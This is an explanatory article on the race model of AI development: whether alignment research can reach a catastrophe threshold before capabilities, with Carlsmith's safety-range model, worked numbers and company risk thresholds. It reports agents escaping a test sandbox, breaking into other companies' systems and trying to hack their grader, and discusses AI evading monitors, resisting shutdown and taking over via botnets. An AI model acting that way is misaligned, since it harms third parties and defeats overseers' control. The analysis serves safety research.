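# The race model of AI development: whether alignment can stay ahead of capabilities

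## Capabilities, alignment and the two meanings of an AI race

In the race model of AI development, the danger from advanced AI is a problem of timing. AI systems are becoming more capable while researchers are learning how to make them do what people want, which is called alignment. According to the model, alignment must be good enough for the first dangerous systems before anyone builds them, and it must keep up afterwards. The idea has roots in the philosophy of technology of the early 2000s. By 2026 the heads and staff of the largest AI companies were using it in public.

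### Basic terms

*Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, for whatever purpose, such as finding weaknesses in software. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, writes in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of AI companies, that AI agents can now discover and exploit weaknesses in real software. (An agent is an AI system that acts by itself, for instance by running programs, as well as answering questions.) The same skill can help an owner repair the software or a thief break into it.

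*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and the word also covers research on how to do so. A failure of alignment became public in July 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had given a group of agents a cybersecurity test inside a locked environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on the test. Nobody had asked them to attack these targets. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

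These agents had plenty of skill but used it in the wrong way, and the way developers build AI systems explains how this can happen. Developers shape a system's behaviour through training instead of writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its output scores highly, and the score depends mostly on results. One system may learn to do the task, while another may learn to get a high score by any means available. An observer cannot tell them apart as long as doing the task is the easiest way to score highly. Further training makes both more skilful, including making the second better at finding ways to score highly that nobody wanted.

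In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compares developing an AI system to growing a plant, because developers choose the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that emerges. Questioning the finished system gives only limited evidence of whether it is aligned, because a deceptive system is also likely to give reassuring answers.

Alignment in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A system that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon is doing what its user intends. That is misuse, and developers need other safeguards against it. The race model is about systems that pursue something their developers and users did not intend.

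*Loss of control* happens when people can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off. As a large-scale example, Amodei worries that within six to twelve months of September 2026, a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable and about as misaligned, could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one hidden controller. He thinks the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars, but he gives no probability for such a takeover. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) identifies *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, as a development that might raise the risk.

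An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control to AI counts as one when it is irreversible and leaves humanity unable to decide its own future. Amodei's botnet would not count if people eventually got their computers back and rebuilt.

### Two kinds of race

In the news, "the AI race" usually means a competition between companies, or between the United States and China, to build the most powerful AI first. Axios likened the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a standard case in game theory. Two companies may both prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each reasons that pressing on would give it the lead if its rival slowed and keep it from falling behind if its rival didn't. Both therefore press on, and both get the outcome they like less.

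Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who has also set out the race model, uses "race" in the competitive sense in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, where he writes that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. Anthropic has since taken a small step towards stopping. It delayed the pretraining (the first, large stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called this a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company can delay this long without losing its place, so the delay is little evidence of whether any company would stop.

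The race model describes a different contest, between alignment research and capability research. The same companies fund both, and nobody gains if alignment research falls behind. This contest would continue even if the world had only one AI developer, since that company could still build a system it did not know how to align. Conversely, fierce competition between companies would be much less dangerous if alignment research were already far ahead.

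Competition matters to the race model because it changes how fast capabilities and alignment advance. A company that fears its rivals has reason to put its people and computing power into capabilities and to cut short its safety checks, while a developer with a comfortable lead can wait. In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued that limits on chip exports to China could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to advance *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside AI models, before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reached that point at the same time, he expected geopolitical incentives to make any slowdown practically impossible.

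Anthropic's own strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is distinct from both of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that one company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them, partly because job candidates choose employers on those grounds. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits to a tension, since the method works best for the company in the lead, and being in the lead accelerates the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence as well as to the top, and induces others to do both. In the race model, the strategy helps only if it advances alignment more than capabilities, which is hard to measure from outside.

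### From Bostrom to the AI companies

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew attention to the order in which technologies arrive. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people might be able to influence how fast different technologies develop, and therefore the order in which they appear. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others, and called this policy *differential technological development*. For example, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors to come before biological weapons. On this view, delaying both a weapon and its vaccine by five years achieves little, because they still arrive in the same order.

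AI fits the scheme less well than vaccines do, because alignment is a property of the same systems whose capabilities cause the concern. In February 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, on artificial general intelligence, which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The company called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capabilities separately, and reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase.

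Raising the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress is a weaker aim than having safety in place before the capabilities that require it. Suppose both kinds of progress could be measured on one scale and started level. Capabilities advance by 10 units and safety by 1 in the first year, then by 20 and 4 in the second. The ratio doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, but the gap grows from 9 units to 25 by the end of the second year. Safety starts to catch up only when the ratio passes 1, and it may still catch up too late.

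In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, within four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other groups, where alignment research continued. Leike wrote at the time that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products, though this is one side's account. He moved to Anthropic, and in 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

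Amodei made the race explicit in April 2025, when he wrote of "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million *features*, combinations of artificial neurons that stand for a recognisable concept, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. In another experiment, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3% of the total.

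Amodei's dates were less encouraging. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. But he also thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Taken at face value, these dates put reliable interpretability at least three years after such AI, a longer gap than the one- or two-year lead he hoped export controls would provide. He did not regard the race as all-or-nothing, however, since each advance in interpretability lets researchers find more problems, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Interpretability is also only one part of alignment. Amodei compared it to a medical scan, and developers still need ways to fix the problems it reveals.

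### What the pacing texts of 2026 ask for

In the 2025 essay, Amodei wrote of AI development that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". A year and a half later he also wanted to slow development down, and by then many people in the industry had publicly endorsed a more cautious version of that idea.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026, asks the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories fear that AI that automates AI research will push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They want the means to slow down if necessary, but are not asking for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) points out. One copy of the letter lists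 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's response, quoted in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026), placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown to give risk prevention time to keep up. He cited the Hugging Face attack and a sharp acceleration in AI progress since roughly that summer, which he attributed mainly to AI's growing ability to build its successors. He proposed three steps. First, AI companies should give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries should coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments should seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows. Anthropic committed to the first step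 without waiting for others. In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

His November 2026 sequel turned the plan into five principles for legislation, two of which bear directly on the race between alignment and capabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) sets them out. One, a speed limit on self-improvement, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. According to Lotz, Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version. The other, pacing, would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without equivalent improvements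 in safety. Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes no values for them.

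## The model stated exactly: two lines, a threshold and two conditions

To apply Amodei's pacing rule, an agency would have to measure capability, measure safety on a comparable scale and choose the threshold. The race model uses the same three quantities, and stating it exactly shows which combinations of them lead to failure.

### Two finish lines

Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who commented on *Pacing the Frontier*, supposes that above some threshold of capability, a misaligned AI system could cause an existential catastrophe. Capability research reaches its finish line when somebody builds a system above that threshold (an "x-risk-capable" system), and alignment research reaches its finish line when people know how to align one. The race is lost if capability research finishes first, because a system that could destroy humanity's prospects would then exist and nobody would know how to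 align it.

If alignment finishes first, people can align the first x-risk-capable system, but more capable ones will follow and the old methods may not work on them. Finishing first is therefore necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. Gao concentrates on finishing first because he thinks alignment may well fail to do even that, and he suspects that a lag would become permanent once AI systems do most AI research. He says he is not very confident in the model and names several ways it could be wrong, for example if alignment turns out to be easy.

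The model makes at least four assumptions. The first is that all AI systems can be ranked on one scale of capability, although real systems are uneven. A system might be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at following a plan for several months, and the danger may depend more on the combination of the two than on either skill alone.

The model also assumes a sharp capability threshold, above which a misaligned system can cause an existential catastrophe and below which no system can, however badly misaligned. The threshold can lie anywhere, and nobody needs to know where it is, but the model's exact prediction of success or failure depends on its being sharp.

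Progress in alignment must also be comparable with progress in capabilities, but a better method for detecting deception and a higher score on a programming test have no common unit. The model therefore measures alignment by the most capable system that people know how to align, which puts both kinds of progress on the capability scale. The order in which they reach the threshold doesn't depend on how anyone numbers that scale. Stretching its upper half, for example, would move the marks for capabilities and alignment together without changing which reaches the threshold first. Rates of progress do depend on the numbering, so a forecast that is a straight line on one scale may be curved on another.

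Finally, the model assumes that developers don't stop before the threshold. A developer that could reliably stop just below it could wait there until alignment caught up, and the relative speeds of alignment and capabilities would no longer matter.

### Carlsmith's version

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, drops the assumption that nobody stops. In his toy model, each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed so far, and a *safety range*, the most powerful AI it can develop and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. "Powerful" covers both what a system can do and what people allow it to do, so a developer can advance its frontier without training anything new, for instance by giving an existing model internet access.

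Anything that extends the safety range counts as *safety progress*. A developer can extend it by gaining better control over an AI's motivations, which is alignment in the usual sense, or by restricting what a badly motivated system can do. The developer can restrict the system by securing the environment it runs in or by making the outside world harder to attack. *Control* methods aim to keep a system from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. But according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper on the competition to build AGI, most researchers admit that these methods work only within a certain range of capabilities. Above that range, developers would have to rely more on alignment.

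Carlsmith adds two further factors. *Risk evaluation* means tracking the frontier and the safety range and forecasting where the next step in development will put them. It includes testing for dangerous capabilities, extrapolating from past trends and writing arguments that a system is safe. *Capability restraint* means slowing, stopping or redirecting development when the next step would leave the safety range. One developer may do this out of caution, several may agree on it, or a government may enforce it.

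He compares the undertaking to an expedition through a dark cave where toxic slime covers parts of the walls and floor. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that helps them see it (risk evaluation). They also need to be able to stand still until they have melted the slime in front of them (capability restraint).

*Against racing to AGI* argues that much safety research consists of risk evaluation, and that a developer gains little by learning that its next model is unsafe if competition will force it to release the model anyway. Under Gao's assumption that nobody stops at the line, risk evaluation can still help researchers decide where to direct their work, but it can't hold back capabilities.

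Restraint without good evaluation fails in another way, because the developer has to leave a margin for measurement error. Suppose it can measure its safety range only to within 8 points. If its estimate is 100, the true figure may be as low as 92, so it must stop at 92 to be sure. Better measurement would let it go further at the same level of risk, even with no progress in alignment.

Carlsmith also extends the picture to several developers, each with its own frontier and safety range. Suppose one company has a frontier of 110 and a safety range of 115, while another has a frontier of 105 and a safety range of 90. The world's best safety range exceeds the capability of the world's most capable system, yet the second company has built something it can't use safely. If the threshold is 100, that company alone is enough for failure in the model. The first company's own caution does not make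 its rival cautious, but publishing its safety research might raise the rival's safety range.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the model simplifies capability, which has many dimensions. He thinks it extends naturally, with the safety range becoming a region and developers having to stay out of the unsafe parts. Safety is also a matter of degree, so one can set a standard, such as a given probability of failure, and draw the range accordingly. He takes no position on how hard alignment is. He notes that if AI turned out to be safe by default, the safety range might have no upper limit, in which case capabilities could never exceed it.

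By "safely", Carlsmith mainly means without a full loss of control, though he says that the model can also cover less serious misbehaviour. When the two versions are combined, the narrow meaning would make every system below the threshold safe by definition, since none could cause such a loss, and the safety range could never fall short of the threshold. The race model therefore needs the broader meaning, on which a system is outside the safety range if its developer can't prevent it from doing serious things that nobody intended. By that standard, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were outside OpenAI's safety range, at least as the company was running them, although they did not cause an existential catastrophe.

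### The two conditions in symbols

Let C(t) be a developer's capability frontier at time t, S(t) its safety range and C* the threshold, all on one scale. The model sets two conditions for success:

- Alignment-first condition: S ≥ C* when C reaches C*.
- Keeping-pace condition: S ≥ C at all later times.

If C rises smoothly, the alignment-first condition is the same as the keeping-pace condition at the moment C reaches C*. But developers release models one at a time, and a new model may be much more capable than the last. Suppose C* is 100, S is 105, and a company goes from a model at 90 to one at 120. The company meets the alignment-first condition because S reached the threshold in time, but it breaks the keeping-pace condition because its new model is 15 points above S. A company near the threshold therefore has to compare S with the capability of the model it is about to build, because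 getting S to C* may not be enough.

In the model, alignment can trail capabilities before C* without existential harm. If C is at 80 and S is at 50, a developer has systems that it can't use safely, and people may get hurt, but humanity can recover and S can still reach 100 in time. Carlsmith's rule is stricter under the broad meaning of safety, because it requires the frontier to stay within the range from the start. Alignment can also lead before C* and still be behind when C gets there. If S is at 80 and gains 4 a year while C is at 60 and gains 10, C reaches 100 in four years, when S is only 96.

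A developer can also satisfy both conditions by never reaching C*. Carlsmith calls this kind of outcome *costly non-failure*, in which people avoid losing control but give up some of the main benefits of superintelligent AI. He uses *victory* only for avoiding loss of control while also getting those benefits.

Even when both conditions hold, a developer that could build a system safely may choose a cheaper and more dangerous method. Carlsmith lists this among the complications he sets aside. The conditions guarantee safety only if the developer uses the safe method, because S measures what a developer is able to do, not what it does.

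### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The threshold C* is 100. The frontier C stands at 60 and gains 10 points a year, while the safety range S stands at 40 and gains 12.

C needs 40 points to reach the threshold and gets there in four years, while S needs 60 and takes five. When C reaches the threshold, S is at 88, so the alignment-first condition fails and the model predicts catastrophe. This happens even though alignment advances faster throughout and narrows the gap from 20 points to 12. S would catch up with C in the tenth year, at 160, but by then developers would have spent six years building x-risk-capable systems that they didn't know how to align.

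How fast would alignment have to be? S must cover its distance to the threshold in no more time than C needs for its own. So the rate of S divided by the rate of C must be at least

(C* − S today) / (C* − C today) = 60 / 40 = 1.5.

The actual ratio is 12 to 10, or 1.2, which is too low.

Slowing C to 8 points a year gives a tie, since C then also takes five years. A tie satisfies the condition, but with no margin for error. Speeding S up to 15 points a year would also give a tie, after four years. So would an extra year of past alignment work at the usual 12 points, which would have put S at 52 today. In this example, a year's head start has the same effect as a 25% increase in the rate of alignment progress.

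If C instead gains 20 points a year, it reaches the threshold in two years, by which time S has gained only 24 points instead of 48 and stands at 64. *Against racing to AGI* explains that when AI development runs twice as fast, newer systems replace old ones in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use systems at any given level of capability for safety research. Competition that draws labour away from safety would also slow the growth of S. The calculation assumes that a year of alignment research is worth the same whatever models are available to study. If alignment researchers learn much more from better models, going faster reduces the level S reaches by the threshold less than these numbers suggest, and slowing down raises it less.

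The distance to the threshold also matters, and a more distant one helps alignment only when S grows faster than C. Here S starts behind but is catching up. If C* were 80, C would reach it in two years, with S still 16 points short. If C* were 160, both would reach it in ten years. In the earlier case, where S started at 80 and gained only 4 a year, a distant threshold would hurt, because C would overtake S at about 93.

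Now suppose developers limit C's growth to 5 points a year while S still gains 12. S reaches the threshold in year 5 and C in year 8, so developers meet the alignment-first condition with three years to spare. In year 8, S is at 136 and leads C by 36 points.

Then C speeds up to 30 points a year, perhaps because AI systems have taken over much of the research, while S continues at 12. The lead shrinks by 18 points a year and is gone by year 10, when both are at 160. After that, C is ahead. The developers met the alignment-first condition comfortably, but two years later they break the keeping-pace condition. To prevent this, they would have to hold C to 12 points a year once the lead was gone, or bring S up to 30 by then. A larger lead would only postpone the failure. At these rates, a lead of 72 points would last four years.

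### When the dates are uncertain

Nobody knows the rates or the threshold, so it is natural to ask for a probability instead. The simplest version treats the two arrivals as random and independent. Let alignment reach the threshold at a constant rate of *a* per year and capabilities at a constant rate of *c*. The waiting times then follow exponential distributions, with means of 1/*a* and 1/*c* years. In any short interval before either has arrived, the chances that alignment and capabilities arrive are in the proportion *a* to *c*. This holds at every date, so

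probability that alignment comes first = *a* / (*a* + *c*).

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mean wait is 20 years for alignment and 10 for capabilities. Then *a* is 0.05, *c* is 0.1 and alignment comes first with probability one third. Alignment has this chance only because the waits vary around their means. If both waits always equalled their means, capabilities would certainly come first.

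Doubling both rates changes only the dates, as with Bostrom's weapon and vaccine. Alignment still arrives first one time in three, but the first arrival comes after 3⅓ years on average instead of 6⅔. Halving *c* alone, so that capabilities take 20 years on average, raises the probability that alignment arrives first to one half, as does doubling *a* alone. Reaching 90% is much harder, because alignment's rate would have to be nine times that of capabilities. If capabilities take ten years on average, alignment would have to take little more than one.

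The exponential distribution gives a convenient formula, but it makes the strong assumption that the *hazard* is constant. The hazard is the chance that something happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), applies this idea to catastrophe itself, replacing the sharp threshold with a hazard that varies with capability. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, a probability of about 11%. By the same arithmetic, capabilities arriving at a rate of 0.1 a year have a 63% chance of reaching the threshold within ten years.

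Constant hazard means that past work does not shorten the expected wait. If alignment researchers have worked for ten years without success, their expected wait is still 20 years. The straight lines of the worked example make the opposite assumption, that every year of work brings the finish closer by a known amount. Real research probably lies somewhere in between. The exponential version also gives alignment a 22% chance of arriving within five years, despite its mean of 20, and more than half of alignment's wins fall in those first five years. That early chance is too high if alignment needs a long series of discoveries.

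Suppose that alignment and capabilities each require ten steps in sequence, each with its own exponential wait, and that the overall means remain 20 years for alignment and 10 for capabilities. Alignment then comes first only about 6.5% of the time, compared with 33% in the one-step version. Halving the speed of capabilities still raises the probability to one half, because the two tasks are then identical. The slowdown therefore adds more than 43 percentage points, compared with about 17 in the one-step version. This suggests that the one-step formula overstates the chances of whichever side is behind and can greatly understate the effect of a slowdown.

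The assumption that the two arrivals are independent is questionable too, though not every link between them would change the odds. If cheaper computing multiplied both rates by the same unknown factor, alignment would still come first one time in three. But if researchers could learn to align x-risk-capable systems only by studying systems close to the threshold, most of the cases in which alignment comes first by arriving early would disappear. A frightening accident might improve alignment's chances by leading governments to slow capabilities.

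People are also uncertain about the rates, and putting an average wait into the formula gives the wrong probability. Carlsmith separates the *problem profile*, the technical facts fixed by nature, from how competently people respond to it. The overall chance of success is the probability of each profile times the chance of succeeding on it, summed over all profiles. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a mean wait of 5 years, or hard, with a mean wait of 40, while capabilities take 10 years on average. Alignment comes first with probability two thirds if it is easy and one fifth if it is hard, which makes 43% overall. Using the average wait of 22.5 years would give 31%.

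None of these probabilities covers what happens after the threshold. If alignment has a one-in-three chance of arriving first, and a 60% chance of keeping pace if it does, the chance of meeting both conditions is 20%.

### What makes failure likelier

Every row of the table except the last uses the first set of invented numbers, in which S arrives one year late and 12 points short. Each row changes only one thing.

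| What changes | In the notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research starts later | S is lower today | With S at 28 instead of 40, it arrives two years late |
| Alignment advances more slowly | S gains less each year | At 10 points a year instead of 12, S arrives two years late |
| The threshold is nearer, and alignment is behind but gaining | C* is lower | With C* at 80, S is 16 points short when C arrives |
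| The alignment problem is harder near the threshold | The same work raises S by less | If S gains only 6 points a year above 80, it arrives almost three years late |
| Capabilities accelerate after the threshold | C gains more than S each year after C* | A lead of 36 points is gone in two years if C gains 30 a year and S gains 12 |

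## Where the threshold lies, and how much alignment it demands

The threshold of 100 in the worked example was arbitrary. For real systems, the threshold is what an AI must be able to do before its misalignment could cause an existential catastrophe, and that depends on more than the AI itself.

### What makes a system x-risk-capable

Carlsmith says that an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended, for example by resisting shutdown. Control is lost when rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. He arranges such outcomes by how much power people had already handed over. At one extreme, a system that its developer keeps in a secure laboratory for safety tests escapes and takes over from there. At the other extreme, AI systems already run the companies, courts and armies when they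 go rogue. Breaking out of a laboratory and defeating the world surely takes far more capability than misusing an army one already runs. The threshold C* therefore falls as people give AI systems more to do, even if nobody trains a better one. (One can also record this as an advance of the capability frontier, as Carlsmith's own model does, but counting it both ways would exaggerate the danger.)

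A company can run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, and a group may manage what a single copy can't. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked as a group, so a test of one copy might have missed the danger. The copies that a developer can afford to run should therefore count as part of the system. Many different AI systems that go rogue separately are harder to deal with. Carlsmith points out that they could keep fighting and trading among themselves and still end up with all the power. None of them would need to be x-risk-capable on its own, and nobody could name the developer that crossed the threshold. The threshold would then apply to the whole population of AI systems, and one careful company cannot hold that population back.

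For the purposes of the race, an x-risk-capable system arrives when its developer first runs it. Some models are never released, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, warns that a misaligned model can do harm during development as well as after release. Carlsmith adds that an AI can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if it does most of the security work. Postponing the release reduces misuse but gives alignment no extra time before the first run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly describes work on stronger safeguards at every stage of training.

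The threshold also depends on how well the world defends itself. A system that could shut down today's power grids might fail once their owners had repaired the weak points, perhaps with the help of similar AI. In the worked example, alignment reached the fixed threshold one year late. If better defences raise the threshold by 2 points a year, capabilities reach it in year 5 and alignment in year 6, which is still a year late. The threshold would have to rise by 6 points a year for both to reach it together, in year 10. The benefit is limited because alignment has to reach the higher threshold too. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since in Carlsmith's model a better-defended world also extends the safety range.

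Danger probably rises gradually, too. Suppose a misaligned system at level 90 has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, one at 100 has a 10% chance and one at 110 has a 50% chance. The threshold then depends on how much risk people will accept. Those who accept only 1% need alignment to be ready when C reaches 90, a year earlier than those who accept 10%. Gan's hazard needs no threshold because it assigns a risk to every level of capability, but an agency that has to allow or forbid a training run still needs one.

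An x-risk-capable system is one that, if misaligned, would have an unacceptable chance of causing an existential catastrophe, given how many copies of it are likely to run, what access it is likely to have, and what defences exist at the time.

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) thinks that AI about as smart as humans has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to build its own power base, because setting up a leading AI laboratory would take enormous computing power and an organisation of that size would be hard to hide. If it stayed inside its developer and tried to steer the company, it would have to keep outwitting people who hold the physical power and may be looking for it. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident of this, and the argument weakens as people hand key jobs to AI.

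### What company thresholds measure

No test can measure all of this, and companies work with narrower thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, a *High* model significantly increases an existing danger, while a *Critical* model creates a new way to cause severe harm. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

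A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack on a hardened web browser that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

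Reaching this level does not make Astra x-risk-capable. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Extinction would kill about a million times as many people as a disaster with several thousand deaths. Unlike a break-in, a takeover would also require a rogue system to keep control of the machines it had captured while people tried to get them back, and to have some way to act outside computers.

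The cyber threshold can also miss x-risk-capable systems. A model that is mediocre at hacking might still be dangerous enough through biology or manipulation, or because people had put it in charge of weapons. But hacking ability also affects the race indirectly. The framework warns that a model able to get past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track all other risks. In the race model, this skill shrinks the safety range because it defeats control methods that the range partly depends on.

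OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is closer to the race model's main concern. A model can count as Critical by bringing about a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining this pace for several months. This threshold concerns how fast C rises, whereas C* is a level of C. OpenAI fears that at such a speed its oversight could no longer identify new risks, including risks to human control. Yet the framework lists only security controls as safeguards for the High level of self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

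OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closest to an x-risk threshold. It has three tiers for loss of control. A model in the top tier surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control. One example is a model that can acquire resources and expand while people actively try to stop it, an ability the cyber threshold doesn't test for. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and the document sets the minimum for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Google DeepMind (2025) has also extended its framework to misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

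A company can also change or reinterpret its thresholds, but it can't move C* that way, because once the acceptable risk is chosen, C* depends only on AI systems and the world. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework let it consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that risk level. With Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, then judged its own safeguards sufficient for release.

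In November 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, OpenAI scientist Pachocki would base them on *perplexity*, a measure of how well an AI model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), together with other measurements. Perplexity is closer to the race model's single capability scale than a hacking test is, but it does not measure what a model can do in the world. Somebody would still have to decide which perplexity value corresponds to C*.

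### Which system people have to align

Alignment must reach C*, but human researchers may not have to take it much further themselves. Carlsmith's own target is a superintelligence, vastly better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. He also sees a case for an earlier milestone of getting safe help from AI that is closer to human level but capable enough to radically improve the safety situation. Such a system, which one might call a *handover system*, could take over safety research, including aligning its successors.

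People who aim for this milestone need an alignment method that works on a single system of roughly human ability, not on a superintelligence. The method can be clumsy, because the handover system's job is to find better ones for later systems. The main objection is that competition may leave the handover system almost no time to do so.

The worked example illustrates both points if a handover system is at level 85 and a superintelligence at level 200. At 12 points a year, human researchers can align the handover system after three years and nine months, but need more than 13 years to align the superintelligence. Aiming for the handover system therefore saves nearly a decade of human research. But C is at 97.5 when the handover system becomes safe to use, and reaches the threshold three months later. By then the handover system has to raise S from 85 to 100, working five times as fast as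 the human researchers did. If C* were 80, capabilities would cross the threshold before a handover system existed, and the system could then help only with keeping pace.

A handover system must also meet a higher standard than most AI products. It must not pretend to be aligned while working against its developers, and it must use its full ability on problems where people can't easily check the answer. It must recognise when an argument for safety is weak, because an honest but overconfident system might approve a dangerous successor.

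Some researchers ask for more than an aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith describes "safety at all scales", which means being able to progress safely to the most powerful AI possible, and "fully competitive safety", which means doing so without falling behind even the most reckless rival. "Permanent safety" would rule out any later loss of control. He settles for safe access to the main benefits of a *minimal* superintelligence, one that barely qualifies as superintelligent, because people would then have superintelligent help with everything harder. He reasons that if that help could not find a safe way to go further, humans planning today would not have found one either. The keeping-pace condition sets no final level, since S has to rise only as far as C does.

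OpenAI's November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, starts lower, with a test for going beyond the first threshold that would focus on whether developers can monitor the model. The company would also limit how far AI may surpass people, even if the AI is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

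### Safety as a cost at every level

One can ask how much more it takes to make AI safe at each level of capability, rather than picture a finish line, which suggests a problem that people solve once. The short reference entry *Alignment tax* defines its title term, also called the *safety tax*, as the extra cost of making AI aligned. It credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to pay the tax, for instance through coordination, and reducing it with better methods.

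*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) lets the safety tax vary with capability. Some problems are "once-and-done", such as recovering a garbled signal, which error-correcting codes do with little overhead, whatever the message. Others are "ongoing", such as computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Many problems combine the two.

He measures capability and safety by what people have invested in them, for example in dollars or researcher-months. Let K be the total investment in capabilities so far and R the total investment in safety needed at that level. The required tax is R divided by K. With invented numbers, the three kinds of problem look like this:

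| Kind of problem | R | Tax at K = 100 | Tax at K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once-and-done | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Ongoing | 0.1 × K | 10% | 10% |
| A solution plus upkeep | 10 + 0.01 × K | 11% | 2% |

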